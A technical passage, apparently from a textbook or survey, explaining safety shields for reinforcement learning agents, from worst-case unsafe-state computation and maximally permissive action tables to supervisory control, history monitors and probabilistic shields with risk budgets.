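These lists also avoid the problems that loops cause for the other two algorithms. In the example with P and Q, OTFUR records that Q depends on P, so when it finds that P is unsafe, it rechecks Q immediately, without needing a second round. In the layered example, it doesn't follow every path separately.

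OTFUR's disadvantage is that it explores every action in each new state, not just one. It can stop early if it finds that the start state is unsafe, but it can conclude that the start state is safe only after exploring everything on its list. From state 1 of the six-state system, OTFUR visits all six states, whereas TarjanSafe and iPI visit only two if they try action a first. The difference is much larger in a system with 10^147 combinations of values and a safe loop of a few states.

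## From unsafe states to forbidden actions

A forward search that finds a safe policy gives the agent one way to avoid failure. An agent that is still learning, or that has a goal to pursue, needs to know all the actions it can take without losing the guarantee. The set U provides this. In each state s, the agent may take any action that has no outcome in U:

allowed(s) = {a in A(s) : T(s,a) ∩ U = ∅}

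For the six-state system, this gives the following table.

| State | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fail state) | – | a |
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | a | b |
| 3 | – | a, b |
| 4 | – | a, b |
| 5 | a | – |

The worklist method produces this table without extra computation, because its flags already record which pairs are forbidden. Checking an action while the agent runs takes a single lookup.

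An agent that starts in a safe state and follows the table always has an allowed action. The table lists no actions for unsafe states, so the designer has to decide separately what the agent should do if it ever enters one, for example because the model was wrong. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed response such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available. Without probabilities, the safest action could be the one that delays failure longest, which is action a in state 3.

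### Filters that look one step ahead

A simpler filter blocks an action only if it may lead directly to a fail state. This is the non-recursive rule described earlier, and it lets the agent move from state 3 to state 4 and get stuck there. The filter should have blocked b in state 1, because b leads to state 3.

A filter that looks k steps ahead blocks an action if the opponent can force a failure within k steps of the agent choosing it. With k = 2, it blocks b in state 2 but wrongly permits b in state 1. With k = 3, it gives the correct table. Setting k to one more than the highest rank is always enough, but the highest rank is not known until the backward computation finishes.

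The water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues is a more realistic example of the problem. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before anyone may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. A one-step filter would permit opening it at 97 litres, because the level can reach at most 99 in the first second. After that, leaving the valve open risks an overflow, and closing it breaks the three-second rule. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres before anyone may reopen it, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

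### Why no table can permit more

The table is *maximally permissive*, meaning it allows every policy that is safe from a safe state and blocks an action in a safe state only if allowing it would lose the guarantee.

To prove the first part, suppose a policy is safe from state s, but some run from s reaches a state t in which the policy takes a forbidden action. One outcome of that action, u, is in U. An opponent can force a failure from u whatever the agent does, even if the agent remembers the whole run so far. So there is a run from s through t and u to a fail state, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is safe. A safe policy therefore uses only permitted actions in every state it can reach.

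For the second part, suppose we add one forbidden action to the table in a safe state. The agent is then allowed to take that action, and taking it even once can lead to U at the next step. No policy can guarantee safety from there.

When an agent has to reach a goal, there may be no largest table of permitted actions that guarantees success. Suppose an agent has to leave a building with two rooms, each with an exit and a door to the other room. Under one successful policy, the agent goes from the left room to the right and leaves from there. Under another, it does the reverse. A table that permits both policies also lets the agent walk back and forth forever, so the designer has to rule out one of the policies. Safety does not have this problem, because any mixture of permitted actions is safe.

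Alshiekh and colleagues prove a similar result for an environment with unknown probabilities. For every action their shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. In that environment, allowing the action would lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent did later. The real environment may be less dangerous, but nobody can tell from the model. The shield is therefore maximally permissive only relative to the model, and with a more precise model it may be able to permit more actions.

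### The delivery drone

In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, the southwest wind may turn a move north or east into a move northeast. The grid has numbered columns and lettered rows, with row A at the southern edge. Cells 5A and 5B contain buildings.

| Cell | North leads to | East leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 4A | 4B or 5B | 5A or 5B |
| 3A | 3B or 4B | 4A or 4B |

From 4A, either action may end in a building, so the first round of the backward computation adds 4A to the unsafe states. East is then forbidden in 3A because it may lead to 4A, even though neither 4A nor 4B contains a building. North is permitted in 3A if 3B and 4B are safe, and whether they are safe depends on the cells further north. Across the whole map, the computation finds cells from which the wind can force a collision in one, two or three steps.

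The result depends on which actions the drone has. If it could also hover without drifting, every cell without a building would be safe, and a one-step filter would be enough. The backward computation matters for agents that cannot stop immediately, such as a car at high speed or an aircraft that has to keep moving.

### Restricting or replacing the agent's choice

A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions to find out what they do, so penalties for failure cannot keep it safe while it learns, but a shield can. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action, but replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one.

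Pre-shields are easy to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning, have versions that do. For other algorithms, a post-shield is usually easier. It works even with a finished policy that cannot be retrained, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

A post-shield makes it less clear what the agent should learn from a reward. Suppose an agent in state 1 of the six-state system chooses b and the shield carries out a instead. The agent arrives in state 2 and receives a reward, from which it can learn about a. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of treating b:

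- **Penalty:** The agent receives a negative reward for b and so learns to avoid it without ever experiencing the consequences. It may still choose forbidden actions after training, because nothing guarantees that it has learned to avoid all of them.
- **Same reward:** The agent gives b the reward that a earned. It may then come to prefer b, which works exactly like a as long as the shield is on.

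In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. With the second method, an agent that has learned to choose b in state 1 would go straight to state 3 without the shield.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield carried out. They also warn that replacing actions may slow exploration. The shield can reduce this effect by picking an action similar to the agent's choice, or the agent can submit a ranked list of actions and the shield can take the first permitted one.

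Learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. This holds if the shield replaces actions by a fixed rule and the agent can observe any memory the shield uses. A maximally permissive table keeps the best safe policy available to the agent, but a shield that blocks more than necessary may rule it out.

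A shield saves the agent from spending time on failures, but it may not always speed up learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can also help an agent generalise and understand its task.

### Shields in experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning and tested them on four small tasks. Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the water tank took at most two seconds each.

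In the first task, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a given order without hitting walls. One version of the grid had 9 by 9 cells and contained bombs on which the robot was not allowed to stay for more than two consecutive steps. The other had 15 by 9 cells and a second robot that moved around the centre. Only the agents without shields received negative rewards. On the larger grid, the only agent to find the optimal path submitted a ranked list of three actions to a post-shield and received no penalty for forbidden choices. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths.

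In the second task, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. The shield's input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

The third task was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced this rule and a second one about surfacing without rescued divers. It prevented all violations but did not change the agent's score. In the fourth task, the water tank, all agents found an optimal policy, but those with shields found it much sooner.

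These results suggest that a shield helps learning most when avoiding failure is a large part of the task. The drone experiments in the 2025 survey by Könighofer and colleagues support this. The drone had to deliver a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone, which the shield's model treated as trying to collide with it. Training lasted about 120,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs. The agent with a pre-shield had no collisions and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

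In a second experiment, the drone faced only buildings and wind. A shield that allowed no risk sent it on a long detour around a building, and its final reward was lower than with shields that allowed a small risk. An absolute guarantee can therefore reduce the reward when the worst case is unlikely.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to agents that observe the state with a delay and tests shields in driving simulators. The delay makes the current state uncertain, so an action is acceptable only if it is safe in every state that the system may have reached in the meantime.

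People may also want to know why a shield has blocked an action, and a table with thousands of rows gives no reason. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the table with decision trees, which are short sequences of questions about the state. The first tree sorts states into four groups. If we allow no risk, the six-state system divides as follows:

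| Group | Meaning | States |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | all actions permitted | 5 |
| Critical | some actions permitted | 1, 2 |
| Dangerous | no action permitted, no failure yet | 3, 4 |
| Unsafe | failure has happened | 0 |

A second tree shows which actions the shield permits in the current situation. For a blocked action, a third tree shows what could happen even if the agent chose the safest actions afterward. For example, a car that keeps its speed near an obstacle may get too close to brake in time.

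Rieder and colleagues report that their trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields. This is partly because the trees explain only the current case in detail, so a single small tree does not replace the whole table.

### Certifying that a network can be defended

The backward computation can also help with design, before any agent exists. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses it to determine whether a computer network can be defended against an attacker. The network has five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each machine is clean, compromised, detected as compromised, isolated or destroyed.

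The attacker starts on the gateway and can spread along six one-way links or destroy machines it has compromised. It can use the "destroy" action at most twice. The defender can inspect, isolate, reconnect and repair machines. The defence fails if the database and the backup are both compromised or destroyed at the same time, or if fewer than three machines remain in operation.

The model has 150,000 positions. Five machines, each in one of five conditions, give 3,125 combinations, which Hsain and Almuhammadi multiply by 2 for whose turn it is, by 6 for the status of the defender's rules and by 4 for the number of "destroy" actions used. Of these, 100,000 count as failures from the start. Four rounds of backward computation add 26,270 more, which leaves 23,730 safe positions. The starting position is one of them, so the network is defensible.

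The percentage of safe positions means little by itself, because the count includes many combinations that can never occur. Those combinations do not affect whether the starting position is safe.

Hsain and Almuhammadi then changed the network or the rules in four ways. For each version, they also trained an attacker and a defender against each other, with the defender restricted to permitted actions. The last column shows the average share of clean machines at the end of training, over ten runs.

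| Version | Safe positions | Defender's actions permitted | Clean machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| 13 links instead of 6 | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| Unlimited "destroy" actions | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Two working machines are enough | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| No direct link from gateway to workstation | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

All five versions of the network are defensible. The version with extra links and the one without the direct link differ by only 548 safe positions, yet the defender kept 22.7% of the machines clean in the first and 80.7% in the second. The links determine how quickly an attack spreads, but not which countermeasures the defender has. A network can therefore have a guaranteed defence and still spend most of its time largely compromised.

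Removing the direct link did not change the number of positions found in the first two rounds, but it reduced the number found in the third from 256 to 224 and in the fourth from 384 to 288. The link therefore matters only for attacks that need at least three moves to force a failure.

The limit on "destroy" actions also shows how to include an assumption about the opponent. Hsain and Almuhammadi delete any move that would exceed the limit, and deleting the opponent's moves can never make a safe position unsafe. If they had instead added the positions after such a move to the fail states, the attacker could have won by breaking its own limit.

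The percentages of clean machines are less certain than the safety results, because they depend on the learning algorithm and on how the experiment restarts attacks. The certificate was also positive for all 90 randomly generated networks in a further test, so the study has no example of a network that cannot be defended. The method would be hard to apply to large networks in this form, because each additional machine multiplies the number of positions by five. Ten machines would give about 469 million positions.

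### Deadlocks in operating systems

Computer scientists used the idea long before they applied it to learning agents. In an operating system, a deadlock occurs when several programs each wait for a resource that another holds, so none can continue. The system has to refuse some requests early enough to prevent this.

Suppose a computer has 10 units of memory. Program P holds 4 units and may need up to 8, while program Q holds 2 and may need up to 7. The 4 free units are enough for P to finish and return its memory, after which Q can finish too. If Q now asks for one more unit and the system grants it, only 3 units are free, and each program may still need 4. The programs are not deadlocked yet, and may never be if they need less than their maximum. But the system can no longer guarantee that both will finish, so it should make Q wait.

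In *Deadlock Avoidance for Sequential Resource Allocation Systems*, Lawley and Reveliotis call a state safe if some sequence of resource allocations completes all the processes. But a program may need different resources depending on which branch it takes. In *Game interpretation of the deadlock avoidance problem*, Devillers (1977) therefore treated the problem as a game between the operating system and the programs. A flowchart shows each program's possible future needs, and Devillers constructed the set of safe states using a graph with two kinds of positions, the same kind of graph as the one with states and state-action pairs. Devillers (2010) later argued that an asymmetric game corrects a flaw in the field of deadlock avoidance.

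### Supervisory control

Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* develops a general theory for systems that produce events by themselves, such as a factory in which machines start, finish and break down. A controller, called a supervisor, can disable some events but cannot force any event to happen. The events it cannot disable are called uncontrollable. *Supervision of DES* (Lima, 2002) lists faults, high-priority events and hardware limitations as reasons why an event may be uncontrollable.

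A state is therefore unsafe as soon as one uncontrollable event may lead from it to an unsafe state:

Φ(X) = F ∪ {s : some uncontrollable event in s may lead into X}

The condition that every action may lead into X is no longer needed, because the supervisor can disable all controllable events at once. The least fixpoint is the set of states from which uncontrollable events alone can lead to a fail state.

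Suppose the letters a and b in the six-state system now stand for events. The unsafe states depend on which of these events the supervisor can disable.

| Events that the supervisor can disable | Unsafe states |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0 |
| only b | 0, 3, 4 |
| only a | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

If the supervisor can disable both events, it can stop the system in state 4, where neither event is acceptable. State 3 is then also safe, and a one-step filter is enough. This case corresponds to the drone that can hover.

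Ramadge and Wonham state the problem in terms of event sequences. The designer specifies which sequences are legal, and the task is to find the largest set of legal sequences that no uncontrollable event can leave. This set corresponds to the maximally permissive table. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields as a case of the same theory, in which the shield is a supervisor that disables some of the agent's actions. However, a supervisor may stop the system, while the agent in the safety game must always have an action left.

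Stopping a factory forever is safe but usually unacceptable, so designers often require a supervisor to be *non-blocking*: from every state the system can reach, it must remain possible to finish a task. Suppose state 5 stands for a finished task and the supervisor can disable both events. State 4 is now unacceptable because b may lead to failure there. States 1 and 2 are unacceptable because the only way from them to state 5 passes through state 4. From state 3, the system can only move to state 4 or take an event that may lead directly to failure, so state 5 is the only acceptable state.

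This requirement needs a different computation, because removing a state that cannot finish may create new problems elsewhere. Consider a system without fail states, in which a machine has to go from "idle" through "working" to "done". While it is working, an uncontrollable fault may take it to "broken", from which there is no way out. The computation proceeds as follows:

1. "Broken" cannot lead to "done", so the program removes it.
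2. The supervisor cannot prevent the fault, so the program removes "working" as well.
3. The only route from "idle" to "done" went through "working", so the program also removes "idle".

In general, the program alternates between two tests. One removes states from which an uncontrollable event may lead to a removed state, and the other removes states from which the remaining events can no longer lead to a finished task. The program stops when neither test removes anything. Each round can take time linear in the number of transitions, and there may be as many rounds as states, so this simple method can take much longer than the backward computation for safety alone.

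There is still a largest set of acceptable states, because the union of two sets that pass both tests also passes them. However, a non-blocking supervisor only keeps it possible for the agent to finish. In the building with two rooms, the supervisor would permit every door, so the agent could walk back and forth forever.

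## Rules about history and rules that tolerate risk

The backward computation starts from a set of fail states. A rule about the past, such as the valve rule for the water tank, can be written as a set of fail states once the state records enough history. A rule that allows failure with a small probability is harder to handle because a table of permitted actions is no longer enough.

### Monitors

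A *monitor* is a small state machine that follows a run and records the history a rule depends on. For the three-second valve rule of Alshiekh and colleagues, a monitor needs six ordinary states (open for one second, two seconds, or at least three, and the same for closed) and a "broken" state for violations. If the agent closes the valve after it has been open for two seconds, the monitor moves to "broken" and stays there.

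To enforce the rule, we combine the system with the monitor, using what is called the *product construction*. Each combined state consists of a system state and a monitor state, and both change at every step. A combined state is a fail state if the system has failed or the monitor is in "broken". The backward computation then works unchanged.

If the system has n states and the monitor has q, the combined system has up to nq states, and each of the m state-action pairs appears up to q times. A monitor has exactly one next state for each step, so actions have no more outcomes than before, and the worklist method takes O(bmq) time instead of O(bm). With several rules, the monitors' state counts multiply, so three monitors with ten states each can make the system 1,000 times larger.

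The water tank becomes a game with 602 states. One represents all violations, and another represents all behaviour that the tank model rules out. The remaining count of 600 is consistent with six valve conditions at each of 100 water levels. Alshiekh and colleagues report that all but a few of the states are safe.

We can find the unsafe states by hand in a simplified version where the level is a whole number of litres. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 while it is closed. Levels of 0 and 100 litres are failures, which leaves 594 other combinations.

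| Valve | Unsafe levels, apart from failures |
|---|---|
| open for 1 second | 96 to 99 |
| open for 2 seconds | 98 and 99 |
| open for 3 seconds or more | none |
| closed for 1 second | 1 and 2 |
| closed for 2 seconds | 1 |
| closed for 3 seconds or more | none |

Only nine combinations are unsafe. A level of 97 litres is unsafe if the valve has been open for one second, because the level may rise by 4 litres in the next two seconds. It is safe in every other valve condition. The table matches the shield's limits of 93 litres for opening the valve and 4 litres for closing it.

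Some safety rules have no finite monitor. Suppose a drone must never have delivered more packages than it has picked up. If it can carry any number of packages, the monitor has to count without limit. Even a finite monitor can be very large. If the agent must always repeat what the environment did 20 steps earlier, the monitor has to store the last 20 inputs. With two possible inputs, this takes about a million states.

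### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Passengers in a car can be hurt by hard braking even if the car never hits anything. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study rules that limit a vehicle's speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The system's state is only the vehicle's position. If s₁ to s₄ are the last four positions, one time step apart, then:

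- speed = s₄ − s₃
- acceleration = s₄ − 2s₃ + s₂
- jerk = s₄ − 3s₃ + 3s₂ − s₁

A speed limit depends on two consecutive positions, an acceleration limit depends on three, and a jerk limit depends on four. In general, a rule of order k depends on k + 1 positions. The simplest product stores all k + 1, so with n possible positions it has up to n^(k+1) combined states.

The shield only needs to store the last k positions, including the current one. Each possible outcome of an action supplies the next position, so the shield can check the rule before the vehicle moves. It forbids an action if any outcome would break the rule, then works backwards from histories in which no allowed action is left. This takes time proportional to n^(k+1) times the number of actions. If every position has at most B possible next positions and at most B possible previous ones, the bound falls to nB^k times the number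 of actions.

In some systems, a shield must store at least k positions. Cano and colleagues prove this with a game in which the environment first reveals a 0 or a 1. The agent then passes through a corridor of k − 1 cells, which are the same in both cases, and has to repeat the number at the end. By then the number is the oldest of the last k positions, so a shield that stores only k − 1 has lost it. That shield must treat both cases alike and therefore gets one of them wrong.

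This lower bound applies to shields that store the most recent positions. A monitor designed for this game could store little more than the number, however long the corridor is. Storing k positions works for every rule of order k, but may use far more memory than a particular rule needs.

Checking rules of one order can also reduce the work of checking rules of another. Suppose a car on a straight road moves three cells per step and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It needs another 2 + 1 = 3 cells to stop, so it is unsafe if a wall is three cells ahead. Once a program has ruled out such a combination of position and speed, it doesn't need to check the jerk of any run that passes through it.

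The level-by-level method of Cano and colleagues uses this idea. It solves the game for position first, then adds the speed limit, then the acceleration limit, and so on. A sequence of positions can be safe at one level only if it is safe at the previous level after dropping the oldest position. The method produces the same shield as solving everything at once. If the lower levels rule out nothing, it has the same worst-case time bound as solving everything at once but does some extra work.

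The methods were tested on a simulated car on a two-dimensional grid, with a time limit of 60 seconds on a laptop. The last column shows how much of the final level the program could discard in advance.

| Grid | Order of the rules | Storing k + 1 positions | Storing k positions | Level by level | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | up to 3 | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s | 0% |
| 20 × 20 | up to 5 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s | 90% |
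| 20 × 20, other limits | up to 5 | 46.5 s | 5.4 s | 6.5 s | 59% |
| 470 × 120 | up to 4 | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s | 90% |
| 540 × 120 | up to 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s | 90% |
| 540 × 120, faster car | up to 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s | 0% |

The larger grid has about 65,000 positions, so there are more than 10^19 sequences of four positions. The computation is feasible only because the car moves a few cells at a time, which makes almost all of these sequences impossible. In simulations, shields with higher-order rules kept the car away from high speeds and sharp turns, and the car took longer to finish.

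### Avoiding failure with probability one

In a finite model, requiring the agent to avoid failure with probability 1 gives the same set U as worst-case analysis. The ranks of the unsafe states give a short proof of this and a lower bound on the risk.

Let p be the smallest positive probability of any transition. In an unsafe state of rank k, with k at least 1, every action has a probability of at least p of leading to a state of lower rank. So whatever the agent does, even if it has a memory or chooses at random, there is a probability of at least p^k that the rank falls at every step until the run reaches a fail state. The lowest achievable probability of failure is therefore at least p^k in such a state. It is zero outside U, because some policy there never fails.

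Suppose that in the six-state system, action b fails with probability 0.1 in state 3 and 0.5 in state 4. The smallest probability is 0.1 and state 3 has rank 2, so the risk from state 3 is at least 0.01. The actual minimum risk is 0.1, because the agent can choose b and is then safe if it reaches state 2. The proof requires a smallest positive probability, which always exists in a finite model but may not exist in an infinite one.

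### The smallest solution for probabilities

To find the exact risks, we replace the set of unsafe states with a number x(s) for each state, the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from s. Let P(s,a,t) be the probability that action a leads from s to t. The numbers satisfy

x(s) = 1 if s is a fail state

x(s) = min over actions a of (sum over outcomes t of P(s,a,t) · x(t)) otherwise

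This is Schmalz and Jain's value-iteration rule with an average in place of the maximum. The correct numbers are again the smallest solution, as Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) recall in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Tarski's theorem guarantees that a smallest solution exists, because raising one state's number can never lower another's.

In the six-state system, the equation for state 5 is x(5) = x(5), which any number satisfies. States 1 and 2 can share any value up to that of state 4. The smallest solution gives states 1, 2 and 5 a risk of zero, state 4 a risk of 0.5 and state 3 a risk of 0.1. The best action in state 3 is therefore b, even though it may fail at once. Action a delays failure but leads to state 4, where the risk is higher.

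The backward computation finds U in at most n rounds, but computing probabilities this way may take infinitely many. Suppose a state has a single action. With probability 1/2 the agent stays where it is, with probability 1/4 it fails, and with probability 1/4 it escapes to a state that is safe forever. Starting from zero, the rounds give

1/4, 3/8, 7/16, 15/32, …

The numbers approach 1/2 but never reach it. The set computation finds this state unsafe in only one round, because its only action may lead to failure.

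Stopping early can dangerously underestimate the risk, because every round gives only a lower bound. Suppose that at each step the agent fails with probability one in a million, escapes with the same probability and otherwise stays where it is. The true risk is 1/2, but the first round gives 0.000001. A program that stops when the numbers change by less than 0.00001 would stop there.

A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the risk. A guess is at least as large as the smallest solution if applying the right-hand side of the equations to it raises none of its numbers. For the state with true risk 1/2, the guess 0.51 passes this test because 1/4 + 1/2 · 0.51 = 0.505, which is less than 0.51. The proof of the Knaster–Tarski theorem used the same reasoning, where every set X with Φ(X) ⊆ X contains the least fixpoint. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues name three improved versions of value iteration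 that produce such bounds, none of which is clearly the fastest.

Linear programming, which maximises a sum under linear constraints, finds the exact answer in polynomial time. The program first computes U and sets x(s) to 0 for every safe state and to 1 for every fail state. It then makes the sum of all x(s) as large as possible under the condition that, for every state that is neither safe nor a fail state and every action in it,

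x(s) ≤ sum over outcomes t of P(s,a,t) · x(t)

In the example, this gives x ≤ 1/4 + 1/2 · x, so the largest possible value is 1/2. Computing U first is necessary because the constraint for the escape state would otherwise be x ≤ x. The linear program could then set that state's risk to 1 and would also get 1 for the original state. Linear programming is slow on large models, so most software uses value iteration instead.

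Könighofer and colleagues often consider only the next h steps. The computation is then exact after h rounds and takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and h. They also use the limit because, without it, a probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as one that allows no risk. For example, a drone that cannot reduce its risk below 0.1% per step fails with a probability of about 63% within 1,000 steps and eventually with probability 1. The limit h could represent the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

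### Why a risk limit breaks the action table

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a run of four steps. At each step, the agent can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The total probability of failure must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take B once.

Suppose the agent has survived the first step. Whether it should now be allowed to take B depends on whether it has already done so, but the state does not record this. There are three ways to respond:

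- **Allow B every time:** After taking B, the agent can still choose A for the rest of the run, so the risk from now on can be kept to 0.1. But an agent that reasons this way at every step takes B four times and fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.
- **Allow B only once:** This enforces the limit, but the shield has to keep track of earlier risks.
- **Never allow B:** This is safe here, but in other systems it may leave the agent with no permitted actions.

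Könighofer and colleagues prefer to allow B every time. They argue that tracking earlier risks is computationally hard and tends to be too cautious, because it restricts the agent for risks it has already survived. Allowing B every time is reasonable if the limit is meant to apply afresh at each moment, but it does not limit the risk of a whole run, which the example requires.

In the experiments of Könighofer and colleagues, the drone shields that allowed a small risk follow this approach, limiting the risk over the next 20 steps to 3% or 5%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable, and notes that the agent may therefore reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

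### Safety and freedom cannot always be combined

A maximally permissive shield that allows no risk makes every policy safe and never changes a policy that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some system has no shield with both properties.

The proof uses a very small system in which a coin toss takes the agent to state L or state R. In each state, one action is safe and the other always leads to failure. If the risk limit is 0.5, a policy may choose the unsafe action in L or in R, but not in both.

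Suppose the agent arrives in L and chooses the bad action. If it would have chosen the safe action in R, its policy is within the limit and the shield should not interfere. If it would have chosen the bad action in R too, the shield has to intervene in at least one of the two states. But the shield observes only the actual run, which is the same in both cases. If the shield always permits the bad action, the policy that chooses it in both states fails with probability 1. If the shield blocks the action in either state, it changes a policy that was within the limit.

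This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because an action that may lead to failure is unacceptable regardless of what the agent would have done if the coin had landed differently.

Heck and colleagues propose two shields that each keep one of the properties. The *optimistic* shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the runs that did not happen. It never changes a safe policy, but it may permit an unsafe one. The *pessimistic* shield assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in those runs. It makes every policy safe but may block harmless choices. In the coin-toss system, the optimistic shield permits both bad actions and the pessimistic shield blocks both.

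The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken. At each step, it takes the risk of the agent's choice, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, and subtracts the lowest achievable risk. It then multiplies the difference by the probability of reaching that point. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1, which exactly meets the limit. A second B directly afterwards would add 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. The optimistic shield enforces the limit in this example because, if a policy doesn't choose at random, its runs that have not failed can have only one history at any step.

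The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 0.3439, and tracks how much the agent has reduced it by acting safely. It permits B only after the agent has chosen A three times, because until then the total risk could still exceed 0.1. It therefore blocks B in the first step, even for an agent that would choose A in every later step.

*Saturated* shields lie between these two extremes. They make every policy safe and cannot permit any more policies without losing this guarantee. In the coin-toss system, one saturated shield permits the bad action only in L, another only in R, and others divide the risk between the two. A saturated shield always exists, but there is usually no single best one, so someone has to choose which safe policies to rule out.

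Heck and colleagues build such shields from the agent's own choices, starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions. They add the agent's choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it, and keep a choice only if the shield still makes every policy safe. The order matters, because permitting one choice early may leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one.

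The shield can also be extended between runs while the agent is in use, but not during a run. In the coin-toss system, a shield that updated itself during a run would permit the bad action in whichever of L and R the agent reached, so the agent would fail whichever way the coin landed.

Tests of the shields covered four models and three kinds of agent. The following results are for an agent that ignored safety in a drone model with 1,859 states and a risk limit of 20%.

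| Shield | Probability of failure | Choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| no risk allowed | 0% | 20.7% |
| local limit on extra risk per step | 24.0% | 100% |
| built from earlier runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| built while the agent is in use | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| built from earlier runs, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The shield with the local limit had no effect, since the agent's probability of failure was 24.0% with or without it. The two shields that used memory and kept to the limit gave the agent much more freedom than the shield that allowed no risk.

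When the agent chose at random in the same model, however, the shields with memory permitted about 72% of choices, no more than the shield that allowed no risk. The shield without memory permitted 81%. A random agent rarely repeats the same history, so a rule learned for one history seldom applies again, whereas a shield without memory can reuse a rule whenever the agent returns to a state. Most of the constructed shields neared their final level of freedom after about 40,000 steps.

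### Giving the agent a risk budget

The impossibility result depends on the shield having no information about what the agent would have done elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent commit in advance. They add a risk budget to each state, which is the probability of failure the agent is still allowed. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also divides this budget among the possible outcomes.

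Suppose the agent is in state s with budget y and chooses action a. For each outcome t, it picks a new budget v(t) that meets two conditions:

1. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, is at most y.
2. Each v(t) is at least the lowest achievable risk in t, or a safe upper bound on it.

The first condition ensures that the total risk never exceeds the original limit, and the second ensures that the agent can always continue within its budget.

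In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the fail state needs a budget of 1, which uses 0.1 · 1 = 0.1. Nothing is left for the other outcome, so the agent has to choose A from then on. If it takes A, it keeps the whole budget for later.

In the coin-toss system, the agent starts with a risk allowance of 0.5 and can assign 1 to L and 0 to R before the toss. It may then choose the bad action in L but not in R. It can also swap the two values, so every safe policy remains possible, and no permitted policy exceeds the limit. This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive only the run and the agent's choices, not its plans for other outcomes.

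The drawback is that the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions. A trained policy that chooses only actions does not provide budgets, so this kind of shield is harder to add after training. Budgets are also real numbers, so there are infinitely many combinations of state and budget, and the agent has to learn to use budgets without a complete table.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to systems with uncertain probabilities. They estimate a range for each probability from samples and require the risk to stay within the limit for every value in these ranges. They combine a system state, a monitor state and a budget into one state, so the same shield can handle rules about history and rules that tolerate risk. They prove that every policy the shield permits is safe if the true probabilities lie within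 the ranges. Under further assumptions, an agent with the shield can also come close to the best reward of any safe policy.

The tests of this shield covered two versions each of three environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The shield kept to the risk limit wherever it could be built. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist, or the agent earned much less reward. With a shield based on single best estimates, the agent often earned more reward but frequently broke the limit when there were few or moderately many samples. Each test used only 15 runs and three training seeds, so the evidence for the guarantee comes mainly from the proof.

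*ProSh* (2025) uses budgets without a model of the probabilities. The agent learns to estimate the lowest achievable risk, and the guarantee depends on how accurate this estimate is. The theoretical results focus on deterministic environments, where each action has only one outcome and the agent does not have to divide its budget.

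## Infinite state spaces

A model has infinitely many states if it exactly represents real-valued quantities, such as a risk budget, a drone's speed or the time since a valve opened, or if it counts the jobs in a queue of unlimited length. The set of unsafe states is still the least fixpoint of Φ, which exists because the Knaster–Tarski theorem applies to the subsets of any set, finite or infinite.

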